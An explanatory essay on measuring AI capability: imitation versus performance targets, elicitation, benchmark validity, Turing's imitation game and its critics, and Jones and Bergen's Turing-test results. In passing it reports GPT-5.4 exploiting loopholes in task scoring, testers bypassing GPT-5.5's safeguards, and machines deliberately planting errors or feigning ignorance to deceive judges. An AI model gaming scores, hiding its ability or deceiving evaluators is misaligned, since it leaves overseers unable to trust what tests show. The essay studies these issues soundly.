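# Measuring AI capability: imitation of humans or comparison with experts

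## What does it mean to measure a machine against people?

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Many of the systems now tested are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text of their own. They can also use software tools and carry out long tasks. A raw test score means little by itself, because thirty right answers out of fifty could be poor or impressive depending on the questions, so researchers often interpret scores by comparing them with human performance.

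There are two main ways to measure a machine against people. Under the *imitation target*, a system succeeds when judges cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The idea goes back to the game Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to say which is which. Under the *performance target*, a system succeeds when its results are good enough, however it produced them. "Good enough" often means as good as a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. An *expert baseline* comes from people with stated qualifications or experience in the field, and a *lay baseline* from people with no special training in it. A system can meet either target while missing the other badly.

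### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophers that a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability without showing it, just as a chess master who loses on purpose to please a child is still able to win. Testers see only how the system performs and have to infer its capability from that.

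A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do. A model can have an ability without being inclined to use it. For example, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, treats tests of propensity as a separate kind of evaluation.

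That restraint is worth having, but it is weak evidence about ability because someone may find a way around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's model GPT‑5.5. The pattern worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

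Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. For capability they use a standard curve from item response theory, the branch of test theory that places a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability.

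Propensities need a different curve, because both too much and too little can lead to a bad result. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so the product is high only in a middle range. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15, compared with $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both choose badly even though they can do the arithmetic.

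### How scores go wrong

A hard, carefully marked test can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Grade-school word problems, for example, may test school mathematics well but be a doubtful test of logical reasoning in general. The example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only 53.4% of the articles presenting those benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 32.4% included a human baseline, so for most of these tests a reader cannot tell whether a score would be good for a person.

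A *confound* is something that affects a test score and can be mistaken for what the test is meant to measure. If a chemistry test accepts answers only in a strict computer format, a model that gets the format wrong will appear not to know the chemistry even if it does. This risk is common, since 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review required structured formats like this.

Confounds can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI reports an example from METR, an independent evaluator that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT‑5.4. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

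*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. The same model may fail a long task in a basic set-up but finish it when the surrounding software lets it track its progress and retry failed steps. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the amount of text its test models could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the higher limit.

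A score from a weak set-up is only a lower bound on ability. For dangerous abilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for testers to put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly when to stop, because the set-up can always be improved further.

### Four jobs for people in a test

"Compared with humans" can describe very different experiments, because people in a test may provide the behavior the machine should imitate, compete against the machine, judge the results or write the answer key.

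*SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models imitate people. It scores them on how closely they reproduce the answers people gave in 20 datasets, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas, regardless of whether those answers were right. If three people in ten take a foolish bet, a model that imitates them perfectly also takes it three times in ten.

Measuring a machine against people can mean treating them as competitors whose score it must beat. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, note that machine-learning researchers by convention call a problem "solved" once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They dislike this convention because they think it steers developers towards replacing people. For example, *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models against the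 expertise of chemists* introduced a test of more than 2,700 questions. The best models, on average, outscored the best human chemists in the study, but still struggled with some basic tasks.

Judges in Turing's game decide whether a person or a machine produced the words, while judges marking an essay or a laboratory plan decide whether the work is good. These tasks are easy to confuse, but they take different skills. Someone could be excellent at marking chemistry and very bad at spotting machines.

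Writing the answer key is the least visible job, and mistakes in it do a lot of damage. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote to be very hard. The auditors attributed 86 of GPT‑5.6‑Sol's apparent failures to errors in the benchmark. Removing those questions raised the model's average score from 47% to 79%, with no change in its ability.

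*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting test results, has separate entries for the validity of the answer key, human reference performance and human judges. This helps partly because the same people often do two of these jobs. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers. Their average score of 73.3% served as a reference for difficulty, and their agreement as a check on the answer key. Using one group for both needs fewer people, but a blind spot shared by the chemists could affect both the reference score and the check.

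The imitation target always needs a person to copy and usually needs a judge to tell the person from the machine. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) did without the judge. It took a survey of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science, had a language model impersonate each respondent, and compared the two sets of answers statistically. The human answers serve as the answer key in a comparison like this, and factual mistakes in them don't matter because the machine is supposed to say whatever people said. The performance target needs a correct answer key or a reliable judge of quality, which is why the errors in the physics questions mattered so much. It doesn't need a human competitor, since a bridge design can be good enough whether or not any engineer has taken the same test.

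The two targets also treat excellence differently. Performance works like a capability, where more is better. Human-likeness, meaning how closely a system's style, errors and manner resemble a person's, works more like a propensity, where the score peaks at a certain level and falls if the system goes past it.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models and 50 people a set of classic memory tasks. One task was to repeat a string of digits. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled strings of twenty without error. To score human-likeness, Wang and colleagues measure the gap between the human and machine score distributions, rescale it to the range of possible scores, and subtract it from 1. On a scale from zero to twenty digits, a model that always recalls twenty would score about 0.34 out of 1.

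Telling the models to act like human participants made no difference to their human-likeness on the digit task. Wang and colleagues raised it by as much as 0.61 by making the models answer from a memory store with room for only four entries. They wanted the models to forget because models that stand in for students are of little use in designing lessons if they predict, as the unmodified ones did, that students will remember everything.

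### Two systems and fifty chemistry questions

Imitation tests and comparisons with experts can produce very different results for the same system. Suppose a test has 50 chemistry questions that require written answers, so guessing earns almost nothing. Experts get 60% right and lay people 20%. System A gets 90%, writing long, tidy and complete paragraphs, and judges comparing it with a person spot the machine 95% of the time. System B gets 20%, writing casually and sometimes saying it doesn't know, and judges spot it half the time, no better than chance.

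| Test-taker | Right answers out of 50 | Score | How often judges spot the machine | Imitation target | Performance target, set at the expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 | 60% | – | – | – |
| Lay people | 10 | 20% | – | – | – |
| System A | 45 | 90% | 95% | missed | met |
| System B | 10 | 20% | 50% | met | missed |

A's 30-point lead is unlikely to be due to luck. If the questions are independent, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) is about 4 percentage points for a score of 90% and about 7 for a score of 60%. A might even be better than its score indicates, since a flawless chemist would score 90% if the answer key were wrong on five questions.

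A fails if the target is imitation of humans. Its developers could bring it closer to the target by making it get 15 more questions wrong, which would match the experts' score, and write more carelessly. A would fail even without a judge, because its score of 90% is far from the average of either human group. B's score matches that of the lay people exactly, and its lack of knowledge may also help it pass as human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked judges to explain their choices and found that a witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict. They conclude that the test measures "humanlikeness" and is not a direct test of intelligence.

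B may know more chemistry than its score of 20% suggests, so the score does not establish that B is harmless. B could be System A with a *persona prompt*, a set of instructions telling a model to speak as a particular kind of person. Jones and Bergen wrote one for their own experiment, describing a 19-year-old who is into video games and does not have "expansive world knowledge". If B has a prompt like this, its score reflects the instructions, and a tester who took 20% for the limit of B's chemistry would have made an elicitation error. B could also be a much weaker model that knows no more than the lay people do. To find out, a tester can remove any persona prompt, ask for the best answers the system can give, and mark them again.

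Suppose some of the fifty questions bear on making a poison. A's answers could help a poisoner even though everyone can tell a machine wrote them. How much they would help is a question of *uplift*, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous abilities such as bioweapon design essentially test a person and a machine together. B would be little help to a poisoner if it is as ignorant as it seems. But a system that strangers take for a person half the time might be very useful to a swindler, and a chemistry test would not reveal that. This leaves open which target shows what a system can do and which shows whether it is dangerous.

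## What was Turing's imitation game meant to show, and is imitation the right target?

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced imitation as a target to avoid arguing about what "think" means. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". He wrote that if the word's ordinary use decided the matter, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced it with a question about a party game.

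### The game and the prediction

A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and probably does best by telling the truth. She can type that she is the woman and that the interrogator shouldn't listen to the other player, but the man can type the same thing.

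Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part. His new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play.

Turing doesn't say whether the interrogator knows that a machine has replaced the man. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford take him literally in their 1995 conference talk, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. On their reading, the interrogator is still trying to pick out the woman, and so isn't looking for signs of a machine. Most people have understood the game as a choice between a human and a machine. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, agrees with them. He points out that later in the paper a man plays against the machine, and that in a 1952 broadcast Turing said the machine has to pretend to be a man. In Copeland's view, the man-woman game sets the standard for the machine. If men fool the interrogator in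 35 games out of a hundred, a machine has to do about as well.

The famous numbers come from a separate passage eight pages later, where Turing predicts how well machines will play the game in about fifty years, or around the year 2000. He expected a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, but Turing did not offer 30% as the mark at which a machine counts as thinking.

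Hayes and Ford get this wrong. They report that Turing proposed conversations of "say, 10 minutes" and wanted a machine that would succeed 70% of the time. That doubles the time, and it gives the machine the success rate that Turing gave the interrogator. Other writers set standards of their own. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets judges ask questions for an hour and passes the machine only if they then do no better than a flipped coin. The choice of version can decide the result, as it does for an imaginary machine that fools judges in 40% of its games:

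| Version | Length of questioning | How often the machine must fool the judge | Result for a machine that does so 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's question | not stated | as often as men do in the man-woman game | depends on how good the men are |
| Turing's prediction | 5 minutes | at least 30% | met |
| The game as Hayes and Ford report it | 10 minutes | 70% | missed |
| McDermott's version | 1 hour | about 50% | missed |

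### The wrong sum

Turing illustrates the game with sample questions and answers. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621.

The right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but it is a natural one. Someone who forgets to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds gets 105621.

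Fourteen pages later, Turing explains the idea while answering the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could unmask one by its "deadly accuracy" on a few sums. He says a machine programmed for the game wouldn't try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a fault in the machine would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

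The wrong answer 105621 doesn't show whether the machine can add, because it could come from a machine that cannot carry or from one that adds perfectly and knows how people slip. Good elicitation rewards a system for doing its best, but the imitation game rewards it for doing worse whenever its best is better than a person's.

### Does passing prove intelligence?

Success in the game matters for Turing's purpose only if it is good evidence of thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

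1. If a machine passes the test, it gives sensible replies to what people type.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to what people type, it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all. It has nothing to do with being cleverer than somebody else.

Turing's case for the second premise rests on how people judge each other. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answers that, taken strictly, this standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think, and that we avoid the difficulty with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". When examiners want to know whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion, they ask follow-up questions. Turing imagines an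 examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, but the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

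In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block questions both premises. Judges are easy to fool, so a pass may not even show that the replies were sensible. Block's example is a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, the program responds with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It understands nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is "machinish".

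A defender of the imitation game might respond to Block by asking for better judges. So Block assumes, for the sake of argument, that we have a perfect way to tell sensible replies from silly ones, and describes a machine that always gives sensible replies but has no intelligence.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers could in principle write down every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines. The list covers anything the judge might type, so the machine can continue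 this way until the hour is up.

According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

Block's own calculation suggests that nobody could build such a machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he admits is arbitrary), and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he says he doesn't need the machine to be practical. He is arguing against the idea that intelligence just *is* the capacity to give sensible replies, and a single imaginable counterexample refutes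 a claim of that kind.

Copeland thinks Block's objection misses Turing's point, because Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. A criterion only has to work in our world, while a definition has to hold in every imaginable world, including those with room for the lookup table. Copeland also notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the same objection in 1956, twenty-five years before Block.

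Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but questions how much that matters. Each further exchange multiplies the size of Block's lookup table, so given even very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a machine that keeps up a long enough conversation must be doing something other than looking up answers. The test can therefore reveal something about the machine's internal workings, with overwhelming probability rather than logical certainty. In this it resembles an interactive proof in computer science, where one party questions another until the chance of being deceived is negligible. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection and leaves open whether some other objection might succeed.

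McDermott questions whether the table really is stupid. He supposes that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Another program could then automatically convert it into a table of all its replies, much as programmers often store results to save recomputing them, so nobody would have to think up the replies in advance. If we would credit the original program with mental states, he argues, we should credit the table with them too. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and accepts that a machine like Block's would have a mind, because on his view cognition depends on how a brain's outputs follow from its inputs, not on the wiring in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes.

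Shieber's reply seems to be enough for someone who wants to use the test, since no tester will ever encounter the table. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises Block's argument as the worry that the machine may just have memorised the behaviour, and a smaller version of that worry is much more realistic. No machine could memorise every hour-long conversation, but it could easily memorise the answers to fifty chemistry questions. A model whose training text included those answers might reproduce them perfectly and be unable to work out a fifty-first. Memorisation is therefore a bigger danger for a fixed exam, of the sort that testers use to compare models with experts, than for a conversation in which the judge can always ask something new.

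### Can a machine think and still fail?

Turing recognized that a machine might also fail the game for reasons unrelated to thinking. He points out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine may do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but sets it aside because if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

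That is a good reason if the aim is to show that machines *can* think. One success is enough to show this, and it is more convincing if the test was unfairly hard. Similarly, one person swimming the English Channel proves that it can be done, even if many good swimmers have failed.

A tester has to worry about capable machines that fail the imitation game, because "if it passes, it thinks" implies nothing about a machine that fails. System A, the imaginary chemistry expert that judges nearly always spotted, is one example. The problem is worst when testers want reassurance that a system lacks some ability, because they would then have to rely on its failing the test.

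The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, explains the problem with a parable. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anybody has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a tossed pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds do, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both. They agree on a test instead. They will watch a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and if they can never tell which is which, the machine counts as flying.

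The philosophers' test correctly rules out pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, which all fly. It detects only flight like a Nordic seagull's. French accepts that anything that passes Turing's test is intelligent, but he thinks the test is nearly useless because it detects only human intelligence and doesn't measure degrees of intelligence. A spider has a little intelligence, a dog has more, and an eight-year-old child has more still, but all of them would fail.

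Shieber (2004) compares the logic of the test to checking an object against another that we take to be a metre long: if we can't tell their lengths apart, the object is a metre long too. This works because we can attend to length and ignore colour. French's main argument is that nobody, not even a fair judge, can ignore irrelevant differences in this way in conversation. He imagines a judge who polls ordinary people the day before and then puts the same questions to both players. The judge asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and dry leaves as hiding places. The answers depend on associations that people pick up over a lifetime and mostly aren't aware of. "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". The player whose ratings are further from the poll is probably the machine.

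French argues that a creature just like us, except with eyes on its knees, could be told apart from a human because its experience of bicycles and crowded hallways would be so different. Yet nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

French concluded that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass. That now looks too strong, since language models have passed versions of the test without such experience. A judge with poll results, though, would be much harder to fool than a stranger making conversation. French's point about measurement doesn't depend on his prediction. If a machine gives "Flugly" an odd score, that shows only that its associations differ from ours.

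### A badly designed experiment

French's complaint is mostly about what a failure means, but Hayes and Ford argue that the game is a poor experiment even when the machine passes. They write that psychology students learn early on never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A machine passes the imitation game when the judge finds no difference, which may mean that there was none or that the judge asked the wrong questions.

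Suppose judges pick out the machine in 52 games out of 100. By the usual 95% standard, their true success rate could be from about 42% to 62%, so they may well have some real skill at spotting it. After 2,400 games, the uncertainty would shrink to about two percentage points either way. But no number of games with these judges can show that better judges would have failed too.

Much therefore depends on the judge. Hayes and Ford cite the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and will distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would just say red. A good judge in the man-woman game would know this and listen for it. So a good player would have to know it too, along with every other such difference on a list that researchers could always extend.

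Judges of machines change in the same way, so the same program could pass with one generation of judges and fail with the next. When Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, ELIZA, first appeared, some people found its conversation quite human. Judges in the Loebner competition, a contest for conversational programs that began in the early 1990s, recognised many programs as machines as soon as they seemed to resemble ELIZA. Some of these judges also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs full of information.

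Hayes and Ford add that the game can't measure partial progress, because a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose. They overstate this a little, since the share of games a machine wins can rise, but it rises very unevenly. Suppose a machine types twenty replies in a game and each has an independent 20% chance of giving it away. It will go undetected in about 1% of its games. If its developers halve the risk per reply to 10%, that share rises to about 12%. At 5% it is 36%, and at 1% it is 82%. Judges would hardly notice the first halving, even though it might be a great technical achievement.

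Hayes and Ford's best-known objection is that a machine has to be "an artificial con artist" to win the game. Because the players compete, it has to seem more human than an actual human does, so it must watch the impression it makes and hide any talent that people lack. The winner of one Loebner contest sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at the speed of a human typist. Turing's wrong sum is the same kind of trick. Hayes and Ford admit that the deliberate typos are clever, but they don't think such tricks should be central to their subject.

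### Beaks and feathers

Hayes and Ford also reject imitation as a goal for research. Like French with his seagulls, they draw an analogy to flight, but they use it to discuss how engineers make progress rather than what a test can certify.

Hayes and Ford compare making a computer pretend to be bad at arithmetic to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. For centuries people who wanted to fly copied birds. They put beaks on their machines and tried to make flapping wings, an idea that still appeared in a textbook on aeroplane design in 1911. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at first, because when nobody knew how birds flew, copying as much as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered. But the real advances came after people stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability, steering and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems and solved them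 one at a time, with the help of box kites and launch catapults. Experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that provides lift, by working with artificial flyers, and only afterwards could anyone recognise it in a gull's wing. Aeroplanes still can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea, but nobody thinks aviation has failed because of this.

The analogy with flight has not been a very good prediction about AI. Large language models got their abilities by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, which is about as close as one could get to copying the bird. The analogy works better for how we should test machines, which is a separate matter from how they learn. Aircraft builders could ignore birds because they had other ways to measure their progress, such as height, distance and load. Testers of chemistry or programming have equivalent measures. French's islanders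 had none. They were sure that seagulls flew but couldn't say what flying was, so comparison with seagulls may have been the best test available to them. Turing was in much the same position with thinking.

### The game as a thought experiment

Hayes and Ford assume Turing was proposing a test for people to carry out. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, the historian of computing Bernardo Gonçalves (2025) thinks this is a misreading of Turing's paper and that the game was a thought experiment aimed at particular critics.

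Until 1949, on this account, Turing was happy to use chess as the first testing ground for machine intelligence. His critics, among them Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it follows rules, and insisted on mastery of language. Jefferson had also imagined putting a mechanical turtle next to a real one, which he expected to expose the fake because he thought sex hormones caused male and female behaviour. In the imitation game, Turing conceded all of this to his critics by replacing chess with conversation, putting the real thing next to the imitation, and starting with a contest over gender. Gonçalves quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that the idealisations in an imaginary experiment must be concessions to the opponent, or at least acceptable to them. On this reading, the critics themselves had demanded the focus on human conversation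 that Hayes and Ford found parochial.

Turing keeps changing the set-up of the imitation game, with a woman as the machine's opponent in one place and a man in another. This would be careless in an experiment, but he might have done it on purpose if he was arguing that a digital computer can in principle imitate almost anything.

Gonçalves also offers reasons why Turing wanted average people as judges and later said that they should not be experts on machines. Turing had written in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. A person who can predict what a machine will do is not tempted to see intelligence in it, so experts would tend to explain the machine's success away. If ordinary judges began to mistake machines for people, this would also mark the change in public opinion that Turing had predicted.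 He thought that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

In the boldest part of the defence, which concerns the con artist, Gonçalves holds that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. The evidence is a passage near the end of the 1950 paper, where Turing expects human fallibility to arise naturally when a machine learns, without special "coaching", and a 1951 lecture, where he calls it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grows into a form its makers intended. This condition would rule out ELIZA, whose author had earlier published an article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", and presumably the Loebner programs too.

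The 1950 paper doesn't fit very well with the idea that the game excludes machines built to deceive. Turing describes the machine that plants mistakes in its sums as "programmed for playing the game", and the task ahead as finding out how to programme machines to play it. He allows digital computers to take part and makes no exception for those built to deceive. He noticed the tension. Right after the passage about fallibility, he tells the reader to reconcile it with what he said earlier, but he doesn't explain how. The wording is also in doubt. In the printed text, human fallibility is "omitted" in a natural way, which Copeland takes to be a misprint and Gonçalves takes to mean omitted from the teaching. Turing may well have hoped to exclude deceptive machines, and the 1951 lecture supports the exclusion, but it isn't a rule of the game he published.

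If Gonçalves is nonetheless right that the game was a thought experiment, the objections about null results and partial progress don't apply to Turing, because a thought experiment has no judges to recruit or scores to compare. They still apply to anyone who actually runs the game, and Gonçalves more or less agrees, calling Hayes and Ford's analysis of practical imitation tests "compelling".

The con artist is harder to exclude. A tester could make a rule against it, but would then have to find out how each machine was made and what instructions it was given, so the conversation alone would no longer settle the matter. That concedes a good deal to Block, who argued that it matters how a machine produces its replies. The rule would also have odd results for language models. A model that picked up human slips from its training text could take part, but the same model probably could not if it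 had a persona prompt telling it to act ignorant, like the one Jones and Bergen wrote.

On this defence, the result does depend on the judges, and it should. If the game is meant to detect a change in public attitudes, ordinary people are the right judges, and how easily they are fooled is part of what it should measure. But that is a poor reason to use them to measure a machine's ability. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, later proposed a version that uses experts instead.

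French's seagull argument still holds. Turing chose human conversation because his critics insisted on it, but a machine that fails his test may still be highly intelligent. Gonçalves's claim that we learned something when machines began to pass is more convincing. They showed that a machine can master language by picking up patterns of use, without hand-written rules, and few people in 1950 would have denied that using language takes intelligence. The imitation game helped to frame that discovery. But someone who wants to measure how well one of these machines can add still has to ask for its best answer and check the sum.

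## What happened when current models played the imitation game?

No program passed in the roughly thirty years of the Loebner competition, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), but language models did much better in that study. Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, and two colleagues had people chat for five minutes with one partner and then say whether it was a person or a machine. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and, in a later round, GPT-4o 77% of the time.

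This two-party game is easier for the machine than Turing's. A judge who calls everyone human passes every machine, and even a careful judge can compare the machine only with their own idea of how people type. In Turing's version, the judge sees a person and a machine side by side and knows that exactly one is a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report three experiments in this harder format, two of which they first posted in March 2025.

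### The three-party games

The judge typed to two witnesses at once on a split screen. Each player could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that its speed wouldn't reveal which witness it was. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

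For the first experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates, who took part for course credit. For the second, they paid 158 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness, so the machines competed against people from the same group as the judges. Together the two groups played 1,023 games. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes and contained eight messages.

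The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. Each language model got background information, including recent news and facts that all the participants would know, such as the pay for the study. The basic prompt added that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also described the character to play, the poorly informed 19-year-old mentioned earlier, who is introverted, at home in internet culture and fond of slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

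The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
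| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and raised LLaMa's by 18 percentage points, even though it consisted only of instructions on how to come across and gave the models no new abilities.

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can pass even if it needs this much coaching. Every program needs instructions of some kind, they point out, and a language model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. But Jones and Bergen do think it matters that the basic prompt wasn't enough. The prompt gave the models the game and what counted as winning, and they still couldn't work out how to seem human. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,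 says they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

This is another case of the elicitation problem. A tester who had tried GPT-4.5 with only the basic prompt would have concluded that judges could usually tell it was a machine.

### Why 73% is better evidence than 50%

A win rate of 50% could mean that the judges couldn't tell the machine from the person, or that they weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address this form of Hayes and Ford's objection. If the judges were choosing at random, ELIZA would also win about half its games.

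ELIZA won 23% of its games. A judge who guesses picks ELIZA half the time, so if every judge who was paying attention caught the program, guessing decided about 46% of its games. If ELIZA fooled some attentive judges, guessing decided fewer. Most of the judges were therefore not guessing. But ELIZA is a rather lenient check, because a judge who can catch a sixty-year-old program that turns their sentences into questions might still miss a subtler difference.

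LLaMa's result with the undergraduates has this weakness. It won 49 of 108 games with the persona prompt, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%. The students may have been unable to tell LLaMa from the human, or they may have had modest skill at spotting it, and 108 games are too few to determine which is true.

Inattention can't explain a win rate well above 50%, because random choices only pull the rate towards a half. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of 147 games on Prolific and 74 of 107 with the undergraduates, or 185 of 254 altogether. The usual calculation for a 95% confidence interval is:

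- win rate = 185 / 254 = 0.728
- standard error = √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254) ≈ 0.028
- interval = 0.728 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or about 67% to 78%

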